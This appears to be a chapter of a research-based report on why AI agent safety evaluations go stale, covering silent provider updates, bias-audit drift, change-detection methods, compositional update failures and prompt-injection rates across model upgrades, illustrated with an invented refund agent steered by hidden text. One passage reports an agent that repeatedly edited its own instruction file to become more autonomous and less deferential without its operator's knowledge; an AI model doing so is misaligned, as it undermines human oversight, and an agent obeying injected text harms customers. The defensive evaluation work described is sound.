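| Error patterns and mechanisms | Hidden text works better in order notes than in messages | Variable; a pattern can persist while the rate changes |
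| Effects on people and institutions | Staff approve refunds without reading them | Often lower, but the model still plays a part |

The classification is a proposal, and Iacono has not tested whether different reviewers would apply it consistently. It grew out of his audit of 40 journal articles, preprints and laboratory reports published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model named in each was a median of 281 days old at publication, with a range of 11 to 939 days. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, though the newest models tested in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were about 455 to 722 days old.

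Of the 40 publications, 35 included a model family that already had a successor. Only 7 gave an exact identifier, such as a dated snapshot, and only 3 clearly repeated some or all of their tests on a newer model. Iacono picked the publications to cover a wide range of tasks and outlets, with no fixed search procedure and no second person to check the selection or coding, so the figures can't show how common the problem is beyond these 40 publications.

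In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) report a pre-registered audit of 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Among the papers whose full text they could analyse, only 18.4% stated when the tests took place. Of those on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. A language model extracted this information, so individual entries may be wrong, but most papers would still have omitted these details unless errors were very common.

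Missing identifiers and settings are a bigger obstacle than old models when applying a published result to an agent in use. If an old model is exactly identified, the reader can list how it differs from that agent and assess each difference. Nobody can write that list without both the identifier and the settings, so the inference fails at its second premise. Gringras and Salahshoor also caution that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," meaning that their measure of how far tested models trail the best ones should not be read as a measure of error.

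### Evidence that decays towards a threshold

Another approach treats the loss of support as gradual. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) define Conf(*D* | *E*) as the confidence, from 0 to 1, that evidence *E* justifies a decision *D*, such as keeping an agent in operation. An organisation should act only while this confidence exceeds a threshold *τ*, set in advance and higher for decisions with more serious consequences. If nobody renews the evidence, confidence falls over time towards the level the organisation would have with no evidence. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with exponential decay, Conf₀ · e^(−*λ*(*t* − *t*₀)), where Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the test, *t*₀, and *λ* is the rate of decay.

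Suppose the web shop starts with a confidence of 0.95, requires at least 0.80 and assumes a decay rate of 0.02 per week. The team must recertify the agent after ln(0.95/0.80)/0.02, or about 8.6 weeks, when confidence reaches the threshold. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations should base this interval on measured decay rates instead of a calendar convention, but their framework is conceptual and they provide no measurements. Confidence in the formula also decays towards zero, which matches their general description only if confidence without evidence is zero.

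Iacono's remark that "age is not an effect size" is a more serious objection. The number of days since a test does not determine whether or how much the failure rate has changed. The rate may also change in a single step. Sun and colleagues cite a hypothesis-testing agent whose false-positive rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78% when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5. A smooth curve would have put confidence in the old result too low the day before the swap and far too high the day after. Srivastava and Sah concede in a footnote that decay is often discontinuous and that the exponential form is only a heuristic.

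The curve does make sense if it describes the team's uncertainty about changes it can't see. If a provider makes unannounced changes that affect the failure, at random and on average once every 50 weeks, the probability that none has happened after *t* weeks is e^(−0.02*t*), which is the same exponential. After 8.6 weeks it is 84%. The team's confidence declines smoothly even though each change is abrupt, because the team doesn't know whether one has occurred.

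For changes the team makes itself, its change log is far more informative than any curve. A result should come under review on the day a new model goes live, however recent the last test was. Srivastava allows for both situations in R-BED by making a review due when a set period ends or when a component the record lists as a dependency changes, whichever comes first.

### When the old number still looks right

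Suppose the shop repeats the full injection test on the new configuration and 6 of 300 attempts succeed again. The March result was still stale until the retest, because the team had no good reason to believe that the new configuration's rate was 2% and was right only by luck. The new result supports the claim, and its match with the old one is slight evidence that such replacements don't affect this failure rate.

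The failure can change even when the rate stays the same. Say the test consists of 30 scenarios with ten attempts each. In March, all 6 successful attacks came from one scenario, with hidden text in the order notes. In the new test, all 6 come from a different scenario, with hidden text in a customer's message. A filter for order notes would have stopped every successful attack in March but would stop none now.

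Reynolds uses two averages to tell these situations apart. If *δ* is the change in a scenario's success rate, the mean of *δ* gives the net change, and the mean of its absolute value gives the total movement. Here one scenario falls from 60% to 0% and another rises from 0% to 60%, so the net change is zero, but the total movement is (0.6 + 0.6)/30, or 4 percentage points. Reynolds reports a similar pattern in published data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median absolute net change was 0.7 percentage points, while the median total movement was 6.8 points. Someone who kept only the overall scores would have missed nearly all of this movement.

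The failure can also persist while its rate changes. If 54 of 300 attempts succeed on the new configuration, hidden text can still steer the agent, but the claim that it does so less than 5% of the time is now false. A team that let refunds run automatically because of that low rate now has reason to revisit its decision, unlike a team that required human approval because hidden text could steer the agent at all.

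### Many small edits

Suppose the shop's team edits the agent's instructions ten times, and each edit raises the injection rate by 0.4 percentage points. No test of a few hundred attempts could detect a step that small, so each edit passes when the team compares the agent with the previous version. After ten edits, the rate has risen from 2% to 6%, crossing a 5% limit. The team checked only for differences from the previous week, but whether the March result still applies depends on how the current configuration differs from the one tested in March.

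Reynolds argues that a chain of steps can be unwarranted even when each step is warranted, partly because uncertainty must carry over from one step to the next. The argument is about combining different studies, but it applies equally to a series of updates. Srivastava's R-BED does not model how small changes accumulate, and Srivastava advises organisations to set a limit on their total.

A second problem is that a bad version can pass its test by chance, even when the team tests each version thoroughly. Sun and colleagues consider a series of updates that all make too many errors, each with probability *η* of passing its test. The probability that at least one of *G* such updates passes is 1 − (1 − *η*)^*G*, which is 64% for 20 updates when *η* is 5%.

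Medical software researchers call the resulting gradual deterioration "bio-creep". In simulations for *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly under approval policies that did not limit the overall error rate. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that existing safeguards against bio-creep work only if the data distribution stays the same. That assumption is doubtful for an agent whose attackers adapt.

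Sun and colleagues solve this by setting a cap, 0.5% in their experiments, on the probability of ever deploying a version that exceeds the error limit. Each successive update gets a smaller share of that probability, in proportion to 1/*r*² for update number *r*. The first update gets about 61% of the allowance for updates and the tenth about 0.6%. These shares have a finite sum, so the total risk stays within the cap however many updates follow.

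They tested the method on two agents, one that assessed whether drug products were equivalent and one that decided on product launches. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates per run. Without validation, false-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, above the 5% target. With the method, they stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%. The experiments used simulated data with known right answers. The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios, and the web shop can't simulate every attack that someone might invent.

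Nobody can limit the total of small changes without a record of them. *Model Medicine* (2026) describes a single case in which an agent repeatedly edited its own instruction file over 30 days. The edits built on one another and consistently made the agent more autonomous and less deferential. The operator had allowed it to edit the file but did not know about most of the edits until the agent compared the versions.

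## Model changes that the provider does not announce

Suppose the web shop had kept the model it tested in March and changed nothing else. Its change log would be empty, so the team would conclude that the March results still hold. But the model runs on the provider's servers, and the provider can alter or replace it under the same name. A silent update is such a change that affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. After a silent update, the team would assume that the tested and current configurations were identical and would not ask whether the differences matter.

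### Version drift and product drift

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two kinds of change behind a model's name. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider serves it differently, for example with new safety filters, default settings or hardware. In product drift, the provider replaces or retires the model, so the name refers to a different model or to none.

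Version drift includes changes that leave a model's weights the same. For example, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and that these changes can alter the output of an unchanged model.

Providers design aliases to allow product drift, so that customers receive newer versions without editing their code. Abraham and Bucknall traced DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An agent that called this alias throughout would have run on a series of different models.

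Customers can avoid this by calling a snapshot, if the provider offers one. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined use names with a version or date, but only five document a name that customers can pin, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. A name with a version number can still be redirected to a different model. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began sending requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash. A model's retirement date can also depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it with an end date of 10 September.

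Pinning a snapshot gives little protection against version drift. Of the firms whose documents Facchini reviewed, Anthropic makes the firmest promise that pinned models stay the same, but that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Customers see only the answers, so if the answers under a snapshot's name change, they may be unable to tell whether the provider added a filter or swapped the model without announcing it.

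Research on such changes in language models began with a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June of that year and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Facchini describes the study as comparing the same model on two dates, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, say the versions were openly different. If they are right, the study shows how much can change under a family name such as "GPT-4", but not that a pinned snapshot changes.

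### A bias audit repeated after a year

Facchini ran the same audit three times, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Language models played a venture capitalist who reads a start-up's pitch and decides whether to invest and how much. Within a run, the pitch stayed fixed and the founder's name, gender and university varied. Each run covered 216 founder profiles, with 25 calls per profile. The study made 248,400 calls in total over 13 months.

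The clearest effect was that founders who had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received higher offers than founders who had attended a less prestigious university in the same country. Facchini measures this effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average amounts offered to the two groups divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect.

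| Model audited in September 2025 | What became of it | Its premium (*d*) | Successor tested in September 2026 | Successor's premium (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dated snapshot | Still served a year later; shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 0.47, then 0.37 a year later | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Withdrawn on 14 May 2026 from the service Facchini had used | 0.24 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.77 |
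| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 0.23 | Mistral Large 2512 | 0.51 |

The premium favoured elite founders in all 16 runs that used the original pitch, including two runs of Claude Fable 5.1, which had no predecessor in the study. In October, Facchini also gave each of six models six different pitches. The premium was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The direction of the bias was therefore largely consistent, but its size varied widely.

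Whether the bias grew or shrank depends on the measure. Mistral's *d* more than doubled even though the gap fell from 24,084 to 19,691 euros, because the new model's amounts varied much less. DeepSeek's bias shifted from how much founders received toward whether they received anything. Among founders who received money, the gap between elite and other founders fell by about two-thirds, from 30,435 to 9,403 euros, but the gap in the share of founders who received anything rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

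The only direct test of version drift was on GPT-4.1, and the result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Facchini tested nine effects together, including gender, origin and university, and found that the overall pattern had changed (*p* = 0.005). But no single effect, including the elite premium, changed significantly after corrections for testing nine effects and for using only 36 founder names across the 5,400 calls. Facchini's software also did not record in 2025 which model had answered, so the evidence that it was GPT-4.1 comes from the code that made the calls. The prompts were identical byte for byte, so they can't explain the difference.

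Models also vary without any known update. GPT-4.1's premium barely changed in the five weeks between the last two waves, but Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under an unchanged name, more than GPT-4.1's had changed in a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated each model only once, which is too few to distinguish an update from ordinary variation.

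Facchini also compared the notice that providers promise before they retire a model with the notice they gave.

| Provider or host | Stated notice for generally available models | Notice given for the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date |

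OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy permits a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. No contract guaranteed a stable model, and the notice periods appear in documentation that the providers can edit. All are much shorter than a year, the period for which New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool. They also apply only to retiring a model. Facchini found only one dated announcement of a change in how a provider serves an existing model, the one about Fable 5's filter. One person coded the 43 passages behind this analysis, with help from a language model.

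### The theory of evidence anchoring

Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring explains how a bias can persist while the evidence for it expires. It sorts audit results by whether the measured property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and by who controls changes to the model. The web shop answers for its agent, but its provider controls the model. For a property of a whole class in a model that a provider controls, Facchini makes four propositions:

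1. The property persists when the provider changes the model.
2. Evidence about one specific model expires through version drift or product drift, whether or not the property persists.
3. Neither the organisation nor its regulator can see this expiry in the evidence or in the model's response, and no provider is bound to announce it.
4. An organisation that relies on such an audit therefore accounts for a model it does not control, with evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

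The persistence of the elite premium fits proposition 1 but is a weak test of it, because Facchini deliberately chose a property that was present in every model and wrote the theory after seeing the first two waves. Only the prediction for the six pitches came before its data. Facchini predicted that the premium would be positive in every combination, and it was not in three of the 36, which refutes the prediction as stated.

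On proposition 2, Facchini tested the nine effects together and found that all four successors differed from their predecessors. Three of those comparisons span a year, so the passage of time may account for part of the difference. Facchini tested OpenAI's two models on the same day, so time cannot explain their difference, but the difference in the elite premium was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These results and the mixed result for GPT-4.1 support the claim that some part of an audit goes out of date, but they do not show which part will.

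Proposition 3 is true of contracts but too strong as a claim about what anyone can observe. Customers will notice when a retired model stops responding, and Google published its redirect in a changelog. Comparing many responses can also reveal a filter change that would not be apparent from any one of them, as the detection methods described below show.

Facchini infers Proposition 4 from the other three propositions and does not test it. The study also covers only one of the theory's four combinations, so it has no comparison with self-hosted models or with flaws specific to one model.

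If prompt injection behaves like the elite premium, the shop's finding that hidden text can steer the agent would still hold after a change of model, but the 2% rate would need a new test. This is a guess, because Facchini did not measure prompt injection.

### What a bias audit shows about an agent

Each call in the audit consisted of one message and a one-line answer, with no tools, memory or standing instructions, so the audited models were not agents. The audit shows that a measured tendency can differ after a year under the same model name, and that it can appear in a different part of the decision in a successor model. The web shop therefore has good reason not to assume that its injection rate is unchanged, but the audit does not show whether that rate has changed or in which direction.

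The analogy between bias and safety failures also has limits. The elite premium is an average over ordinary requests, which can be measured well with thousands of calls, whereas a successful injection is a rare event that someone is trying to cause. Providers train models to resist injection and update their filters when new attacks appear, so a model's resistance may change faster than a bias that nobody has targeted. Facchini claims only that the elite premium is large and easy to measure, not that it is unfair. A bias audit also has no bearing on failures that a control outside the model prevents, such as a refund that the payment server rejects.

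### The missing chain of custody

A team that can't test a model itself may rely on the provider's published safety evaluation, but it then needs to know whether that evaluation describes the model it is calling. Abraham and Bucknall call the link between the evaluation and the model a chain of custody, the term criminal investigators use for the record of who has held a piece of evidence. For a model, the chain connects the identifier the API returns, the snapshot the provider evaluated, and the content policy that applied to that snapshot.

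Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, covers nine providers that serve their own models and seven hosts, which also serve other developers' models. It has 29 questions for providers, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety reports, and four more for hosts. Abraham and Bucknall answered the questions using public documents and ordinary API access. The providers' scores range from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of a possible 37.

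Seven of the nine providers publish quantitative safety results, and six compare one version with another. But none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the served model is the one evaluated, and none ties its content policy to particular snapshots. In its GPT-5 report, for example, OpenAI gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not state which of them corresponds to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a snapshot offered in its API.

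Anthropic comes closest to publishing evaluations of the exact model it releases. Each of its recent model identifiers refers to one fixed snapshot, and it states that it ran the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released version. But some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

Whether Anthropic fails the criterion depends on how strictly one reads it. Abraham and Bucknall define it as whether an outsider can use public information to match an API response to the right evaluation, which seems possible for many of the Opus 4.7 results. Their analysis also requires a way to verify that the served weights, instructions and classifiers are the ones the provider tested. Every provider fails that stricter version, because the model name in a response is only the provider's own statement.

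The stricter standard is hard to meet with current technology. Chauvin and colleagues describe a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer, but generating it takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A much faster scheme needs the provider's cooperation. The host Replicate offers a partial solution by identifying each deployment with a hash of its content and keeping old versions available. Customers can then call the exact version they tested, though they still have to trust Replicate to run that version.

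One person scored the whole card. A co-author checked whether the cited evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have agreed. The text and tables also conflict in places:

- The text states that four of nine providers document behaviour changes to individual versions, while the recorded count is three.
- The text calls Cohere the highest-scoring provider. OpenAI has more points, 23 to 22, and Cohere leads only as a percentage (62.9% to 62.2%), because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.
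- Six of the seven hosts score three out of four. Only Together AI discloses quantisation, so the other five must have earned the point for immutable deployment identifiers, although the text describes Replicate's identifiers as unmatched by any other host.

None of this affects the zeros for the chain of custody. They are the same in the text and the tables, and Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. The zeros concern only what providers disclose, so a provider may still keep a perfect internal record that no customer can see.

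Outsiders who want to run their own tests may also face legal obstacles. Six of the nine providers have terms that either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in language that could cover benchmarking.

### Detecting a change from outside

A customer without a chain of custody can still compare the model's answers over time. The cheapest method uses log probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking*, Chauvin and colleagues use them as follows:

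1. Send the model a single letter, "x", and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Repeat the request to obtain a set of responses. The values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the calculation.
3. Collect a second set later.
4. Average each token's log probability within each set, and compare the averages.
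5. Check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

The test statistic in step 4 is *S* = (1/*n*) · Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two sets and *n* is the number of different tokens. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first set and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 in the second, *S* is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3, or 0.2.

For step 5, the tester pools all the responses, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates *S*, many times over. If only 1% of the random splits give an *S* at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is 0.01. The tester decides in advance how low the *p*-value must be to count as evidence of a change. With a limit of 0.05, about 5% of tests give a false alarm when nothing has changed, or roughly 440 a year if the tests run hourly. A limit of 0.001 reduces that to about nine a year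 but misses more small changes.

In laboratory tests on five open models, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by particular companies) every hour for over four months. To avoid many false alarms, they used a much cruder rule, comparing each set of 24 hourly responses with the next. They counted a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule probably missed many changes of the size detected in the laboratory.

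It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them involving models with openly published weights. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No list of real changes exists to check these suspicions against. The researchers contacted four companies about earlier cases. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes B3IT, a method that detects model changes from output text alone. It can be used on endpoints that do not return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. At temperature zero a model should always choose its most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly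 tied that tiny fluctuations decide between them. A small change to the model tends to break the tie, and the prompt then produces the same first token every time.

To find "border inputs", the tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then samples each border input 50 times as a reference and samples it again later. In its simplest form, the test reports a change if a token appears in only one of the two sets of samples.

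The false alarm rate depends on the number of later samples. With two equally likely tokens, three later samples will all show the same token a quarter of the time, causing a false alarm. Ten later samples reduce the chance to 0.2% but cost over three times as much. The test almost never misses a real collapse onto one token, because that would require all 50 reference samples to have shown that same token by luck. In live monitoring, the researchers took three samples a day from up to five border inputs and averaged the results. They counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

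Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matches a public record of Together AI redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January 2026.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses the same fixed prompts for every model and so avoids the search for border inputs. Every few hours, it collects 800 short responses and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. These vectors together form a fingerprint. The system measures the distance from each new fingerprint to a stored baseline and calculates a *p*-value by random re-splitting, as in log-probability tracking.

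The system uses a sequential test, which combines the evidence from all the fingerprints since the baseline and signals a change when the total passes a threshold. The new fingerprint then becomes the baseline. Raising an alarm at every low *p*-value would soon produce false alarms by chance, since the system runs several tests a day. Waiting for combined evidence delays the detection of small changes. In trials on a model that the researchers ran themselves, the system detected a new model, new serving software and quantisation at the next fingerprint, but took 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

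Three of the four authors work for the company that makes Stability Monitor, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. But in December 2025 the host Parasail confirmed one alarm, caused by a switch to a different hardware supplier. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint of one model set off an alarm, while the same model showed no change when its developer, Moonshot, served it.

| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT | Stability Monitor |
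|---|---|---|---|
| What the API must return | Log probabilities | Text | Text |
| Requests per check | 1 in the field study | 15 | 800 |
| Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | About $2.20 | Not stated |
| Preparation for each endpoint | None | Search for border inputs | Baseline fingerprint |

B3IT is about 30 times cheaper than the next-best earlier method that uses only text, but it costs more than log-probability tracking, which is the better choice where the provider returns log probabilities.

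### What an alarm means for a safety result

All three methods detect changes in the answers to a few harmless prompts. The web shop wants to know whether its agent now obeys hidden text more often, and an alarm does not answer that. Parasail's new hardware set off an alarm although the host reported no change to the model. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. Even when the model itself has changed, its answer to "x" does not reveal whether it resists injection better, worse or equally well. The shop can find out only by repeating its injection test, so an alarm is a reason to put the March result under review. (Abraham and Bucknall propose making drift of this kind one of several formal triggers.)

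The absence of an alarm is just as ambiguous. If the provider weakens a filter that screens for hidden instructions, the answer to the letter "x" may stay the same because the filter never acted on that prompt. A provider could also route simple requests to one model and long, tool-using requests to another, so the probe would test a model that the agent does not use. Or the provider could recognise the probes and answer them consistently, though Chauvin and colleagues think being found out would severely damage its reputation.

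Some unannounced changes affect only some requests. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, according to the B3IT paper by Chauvin and colleagues. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A tester who sent three probes then would have had a 59% chance of missing the affected servers entirely. More probes would have reached some of them, but normal responses, still the majority, would have diluted the effect on the average.

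Monitoring can also miss gradual change. The field study of log probabilities compared each day with the next, so it might never have flagged a model that drifted a little every day, even if the total change over a year was large. Stability Monitor is better suited to slow drift because it keeps the same baseline until it detects a change. A web shop that relied on day-to-day comparisons would repeat the mistake of checking each small edit only against the previous version.

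A long period without alarms is therefore some evidence that the provider has not swapped the model outright, but much weaker evidence that the filters, the routing or the injection rate are unchanged since March. To monitor the injection rate, the shop has to send some of its own attacks through the whole agent from time to time, with the tools connected and the provider's filters in place.

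## Changes the team makes to model, tools, instructions and memory

The web shop already knows about the changes it makes itself, but it has to work out how each one affects the failures in its register. Some changes alter how often a known failure occurs. For example, the new model may have raised or lowered the injection rate, which the shop can check by rerunning the old test. Other changes, such as adding the bank-details tool, make a new failure possible, so they need a new test.

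### How each change affects failures

| Change | Mechanism | Refund agent (invented) | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model upgrade | The new model interprets all instructions, messages and tool results differently | It follows instructions more literally, including hidden ones | Changes how often failures occur |
| New tool | The agent can take an action it could not take before | It can replace a customer's account number | Makes a new failure possible |
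| Edited tool description | The model uses the description to decide when to call the tool | "Issues a refund" becomes "resolves complaints", and the agent refunds people who only wanted to complain | Changes how often failures occur |
| Rewritten instruction | The model weighs the new text against everything else it reads | "Avoid unnecessary questions" leads it to stop asking for proof of damage | Changes how often failures occur |
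| Accumulated memory | Information from one task influences later ones | A note that a customer is "trusted" leads it to skip checks | Changes how often failures occur |
| Wider permission | An action that a control used to stop now goes through | The limit rises to 500 euros, and larger false claims succeed | Makes a new failure possible, or an old one more harmful |

The last column is only a rough guide. An upgrade can also make a failure possible in practice, because a more capable model may complete a chain of steps that the old one would have got wrong. A new tool can affect old failures too, because its description adds text to the model's input for every decision.

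### Updates that are safe alone but unsafe together

A team that tests one change at a time assumes that the changes don't interact. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. They give the example of an agent whose rules let an authorised group use the bank accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the list. Neither update alone lets Bob use that account, but the two together do.

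The researchers kept the model fixed (Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model) and changed the agent's memory, prompts, tools and skills (saved procedures that the agent can reuse). The updates came from existing methods for automatically improving agents, and no attacker was involved. For each combination of a user request and two updates, the researchers ran four versions of the agent: the original, one with each update alone, and one with both. A combination was eligible only if the original was safe and each update alone left the agent safe and still able to do the task. They counted a compositional failure when only the version with both updates broke a safety rule.

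| Benchmark | Combinations run | Eligible | Unsafe only with both updates | Share of eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Updates that are acceptable on their own can be unsafe together, and testing every pair would not catch all such cases. In 15 of 138 eligible sets of three updates on AgentDojo, and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench, the agent failed only when all three were applied.

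The experiment provides much less evidence about how common such failures are, which Zhang and colleagues state they did not set out to estimate. On Agent-SafetyBench, 171 of the 182 combinations were excluded because the original agent was unsafe or because one update alone made it unsafe or worse at the task. Two of the remaining 11 failed, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 52%. The AgentDojo combinations all use variants of one refund-calculation request and only 11 different updates, so the 22 failures are far from independent.

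The paper also doesn't mention running any version more than once, so the failures could be due to chance. If an agent broke a rule at random in 1.5% of runs, whatever its updates, about 1.5% of eligible combinations would look like compositional failures, which is the share found on Agent Security Bench. The researchers inspected the tool calls for evidence that the violation depended on both updates, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but repeated runs would have been a better check.

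Every pair in the AgentDojo test combined the same new tool with a change to the prompt or memory. On Agent Security Bench, the new tools included one that shuts down systems and one that manages discounts, and an update passed the initial screening only if the agent did not use the new tool. The tool may have made a harmful action possible, and the new prompt or memory may have made the agent more likely to take it. The web shop could have the same problem. The bank-details tool might be safe under the current instructions, and an instruction to "solve problems without asking" might be safe without the tool, but testing each change separately would not reveal what happens when the agent has both.

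Testing all combinations soon becomes impractical. If three components each have *n* saved states, such as *n* memories, *n* prompts and *n* tools, there are 3*n*² + *n*³ ways to combine states from two or all three of them. With ten of each, that makes 1,300 combinations, and one more tool adds 120.

Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor that records which states might interact and checks an action only when all the states in a recorded interaction are active. It reduced the 43 two-update failures to 3. An earlier method that re-evaluates the whole agent after each update left 12, because it covers only the interactions that its test tasks trigger. Checking every action left 1, but added 80 to 140 seconds per task, compared with 20 to 33 for the monitor. These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice, because it judged actions by the same criteria that the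 benchmarks use to score safety, and a team running a real agent does not have such criteria.

### Safety before and after a model upgrade

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts, half text only and half with images, to four models and later to their successors. Human annotators produced 82,256 ratings of how harmful the answers were. The overall attack success rate rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fell between two generations of Mistral's Pixtral models.

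The reported sizes of these changes are unreliable because the paper's figures conflict. It reports a 10% increase for Claude, but the rates it lists rise from below 3% to between 19% and 20%. It also reports a 4% decrease for GPT on text-only prompts, but the listed rates rise from 4.3% to 26.2%. The group of annotators also changed between the two phases. At most, the study supports the conclusion that a newer model can be easier to attack than its predecessor. It tested single chat answers without tools, so it does not show how an agent would change.

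Part of the increase may be because the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than the older ones. A model that refuses nearly everything scores well on harmlessness, and a successor that attempts more requests has more opportunities to produce something harmful. A team that compares only attack success rates can't tell whether the old model handled the requests well or just declined them.

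*ToolHazard* (2026) tested several models as agents in environments containing planted instructions. Newer generations generally resisted these somewhat better than their predecessors, but four of the attack strategies still succeeded more than 40% of the time against GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest success rate on ordinary tasks but was also the most vulnerable, while the small model Qwen3-4B was less affected, which the paper attributes to its weaker ability to follow instructions. An upgrade may therefore bring both better training against injection and a better ability to follow injected instructions, and the team can't know in advance which will have the larger effect.

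The second effect seems to have been stronger in a case reported by Zang, whose employer, Promptfoo, sells software for testing model upgrades. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, he writes that a customer's agent resisted 94% of injection attempts with GPT-4o but 71% after an upgrade to GPT-4.1. He attributes the drop to more literal instruction-following. He gives neither the number of attempts nor the method, and the percentages would fit as few as 17 attempts per model, with 16 resisted before the upgrade and 12 after. The case is a good reason to test an upgrade, but the web shop can't rely on the figures to predict its own result.

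An apparent difference between models can also come from the scorer. *Enmo Safety* (2026), which tests safeguards placed around existing models, first reported that GPT-5.3-Codex followed injected instructions in some conditions. The researchers then corrected the language model that judged the answers, so that it no longer counted quoting or summarising an injected instruction as unsafe. With the corrected judge, GPT-5.3-Codex followed no injections in any condition. They concluded that the earlier gap was largely an artefact of the judging. (How to keep the scorer constant between tests belongs to the method of repeating an evaluation.)

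### The same instructions on different models

The effect of an instruction depends on the model. In *Enmo Safety*'s results from the corrected judge, the main set of safeguards reduced the injection rate on Claude Haiku from 10.0% to 0.0%, while GPT-5.3-Codex had no injections even without them. The researchers ran each condition only once.

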